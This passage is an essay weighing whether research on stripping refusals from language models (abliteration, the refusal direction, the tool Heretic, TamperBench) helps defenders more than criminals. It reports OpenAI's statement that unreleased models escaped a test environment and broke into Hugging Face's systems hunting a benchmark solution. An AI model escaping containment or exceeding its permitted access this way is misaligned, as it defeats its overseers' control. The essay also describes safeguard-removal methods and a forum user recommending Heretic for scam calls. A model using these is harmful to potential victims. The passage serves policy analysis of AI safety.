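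Withholding the research would also have hindered some defensive work. Developers need to know that a refusal direction exists before they can train a model to refuse without it, and the explanation of how nonsense suffixes get past refusals relies on the same finding. Other defensive uses depend less on it. A developer can abliterate a model to test what it can do without its refusals, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3, but can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Lermen and colleagues were already arguing in 2023 that developers should assess the risks of fine-tuning before they release weights.

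Published attacks also let outsiders compare models. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes TamperBench, an open-source tool that simulates many ways of altering a model under the same conditions. The researchers could not have included an attack its inventors kept secret. Rambhatla, one of the researchers, says removing safety features will have more serious consequences as open models improve, but also regards those models as "essential to AI research and accountability".

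So far, hobbyists seem to have gained more from the research than defenders have. Anyone can remove refusals with Heretic, while the defences that use the refusal direction are mostly experiments on small models. That could change, because a successful defence could reach millions of users if it worked in just a few companies' training runs.

Weidmann rejects the idea that removing refusals is a harm to be balanced against benefits. He told NPR that AI is a system that processes and retrieves information, much like a search engine, and that criminals' use of it is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". He objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable, which he says creates a "stifling intellectual climate", but he worries more about concentrated power.

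The comparison with a search engine is the weakest of these arguments. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, many answers gave more help than an ordinary search, and a search engine doesn't repair a program that fails to run. The argument about power is harder to answer, since refusals do reflect model developers' judgement, and Sokhansanj's test requests included one for a poem that is illegal in one country and harmless in most others. But that argument supports letting people alter their own models more clearly than it supports removing every refusal at once, including those that almost nobody disputes.

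The best recent case for unrestricted models came from an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said that some of its unreleased models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the solution to a security benchmark. The Stack's *OpenAI has tough questions to answer on Hugging Face attack* reports that the defenders couldn't use leading American models to investigate because safety guardrails got in the way. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said that unrestricted open-weight models were vital for cyberdefence. His company hosts such models and benefits from their popularity, but the problem is real, because investigators have to examine attack code and a model can't easily tell them from attackers. Closed developers could meet some of this need by vetting defenders in advance and giving them a less restricted version.

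Other lawful users have more ordinary reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse. A crime writer may need help writing a convincing murderer, and a researcher studying prejudice in language models may need the answers that safety training suppresses. Most of them could probably use a fine-tuned model instead, so they too would have had an option without the refusal research.

Alan Woodward objected that offering edited models to everyone is different from a determined criminal making one, but his objection concerns distribution more than research. In the interview with Stokel-Walker, he called the freely available models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, made a similar complaint that advanced capability was now available to anyone regardless of intent. Kurtz may be right, though he has a commercial interest in the issue because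 his company sells protection against such people.

Heretic complicates Woodward's distinction, because a program that makes private editing easy has some of the effect of distributing the edited models. Noam Schwartz of Alice told NPR that removing guardrails was once a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory and that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it. He overstates both how hard it used to be and how easy it is now. Hobbyists had been doing it since 2024, and p-e-w's own example used a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

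Alice also found one direct link between Heretic and would-be criminals. On a cybercrime forum, a user asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. The exchange shows that people with bad intentions have heard of the tool, but not that the first user ran it or made any calls. The fine-tuned models already available in 2023 could also easily write a script for a scam call.
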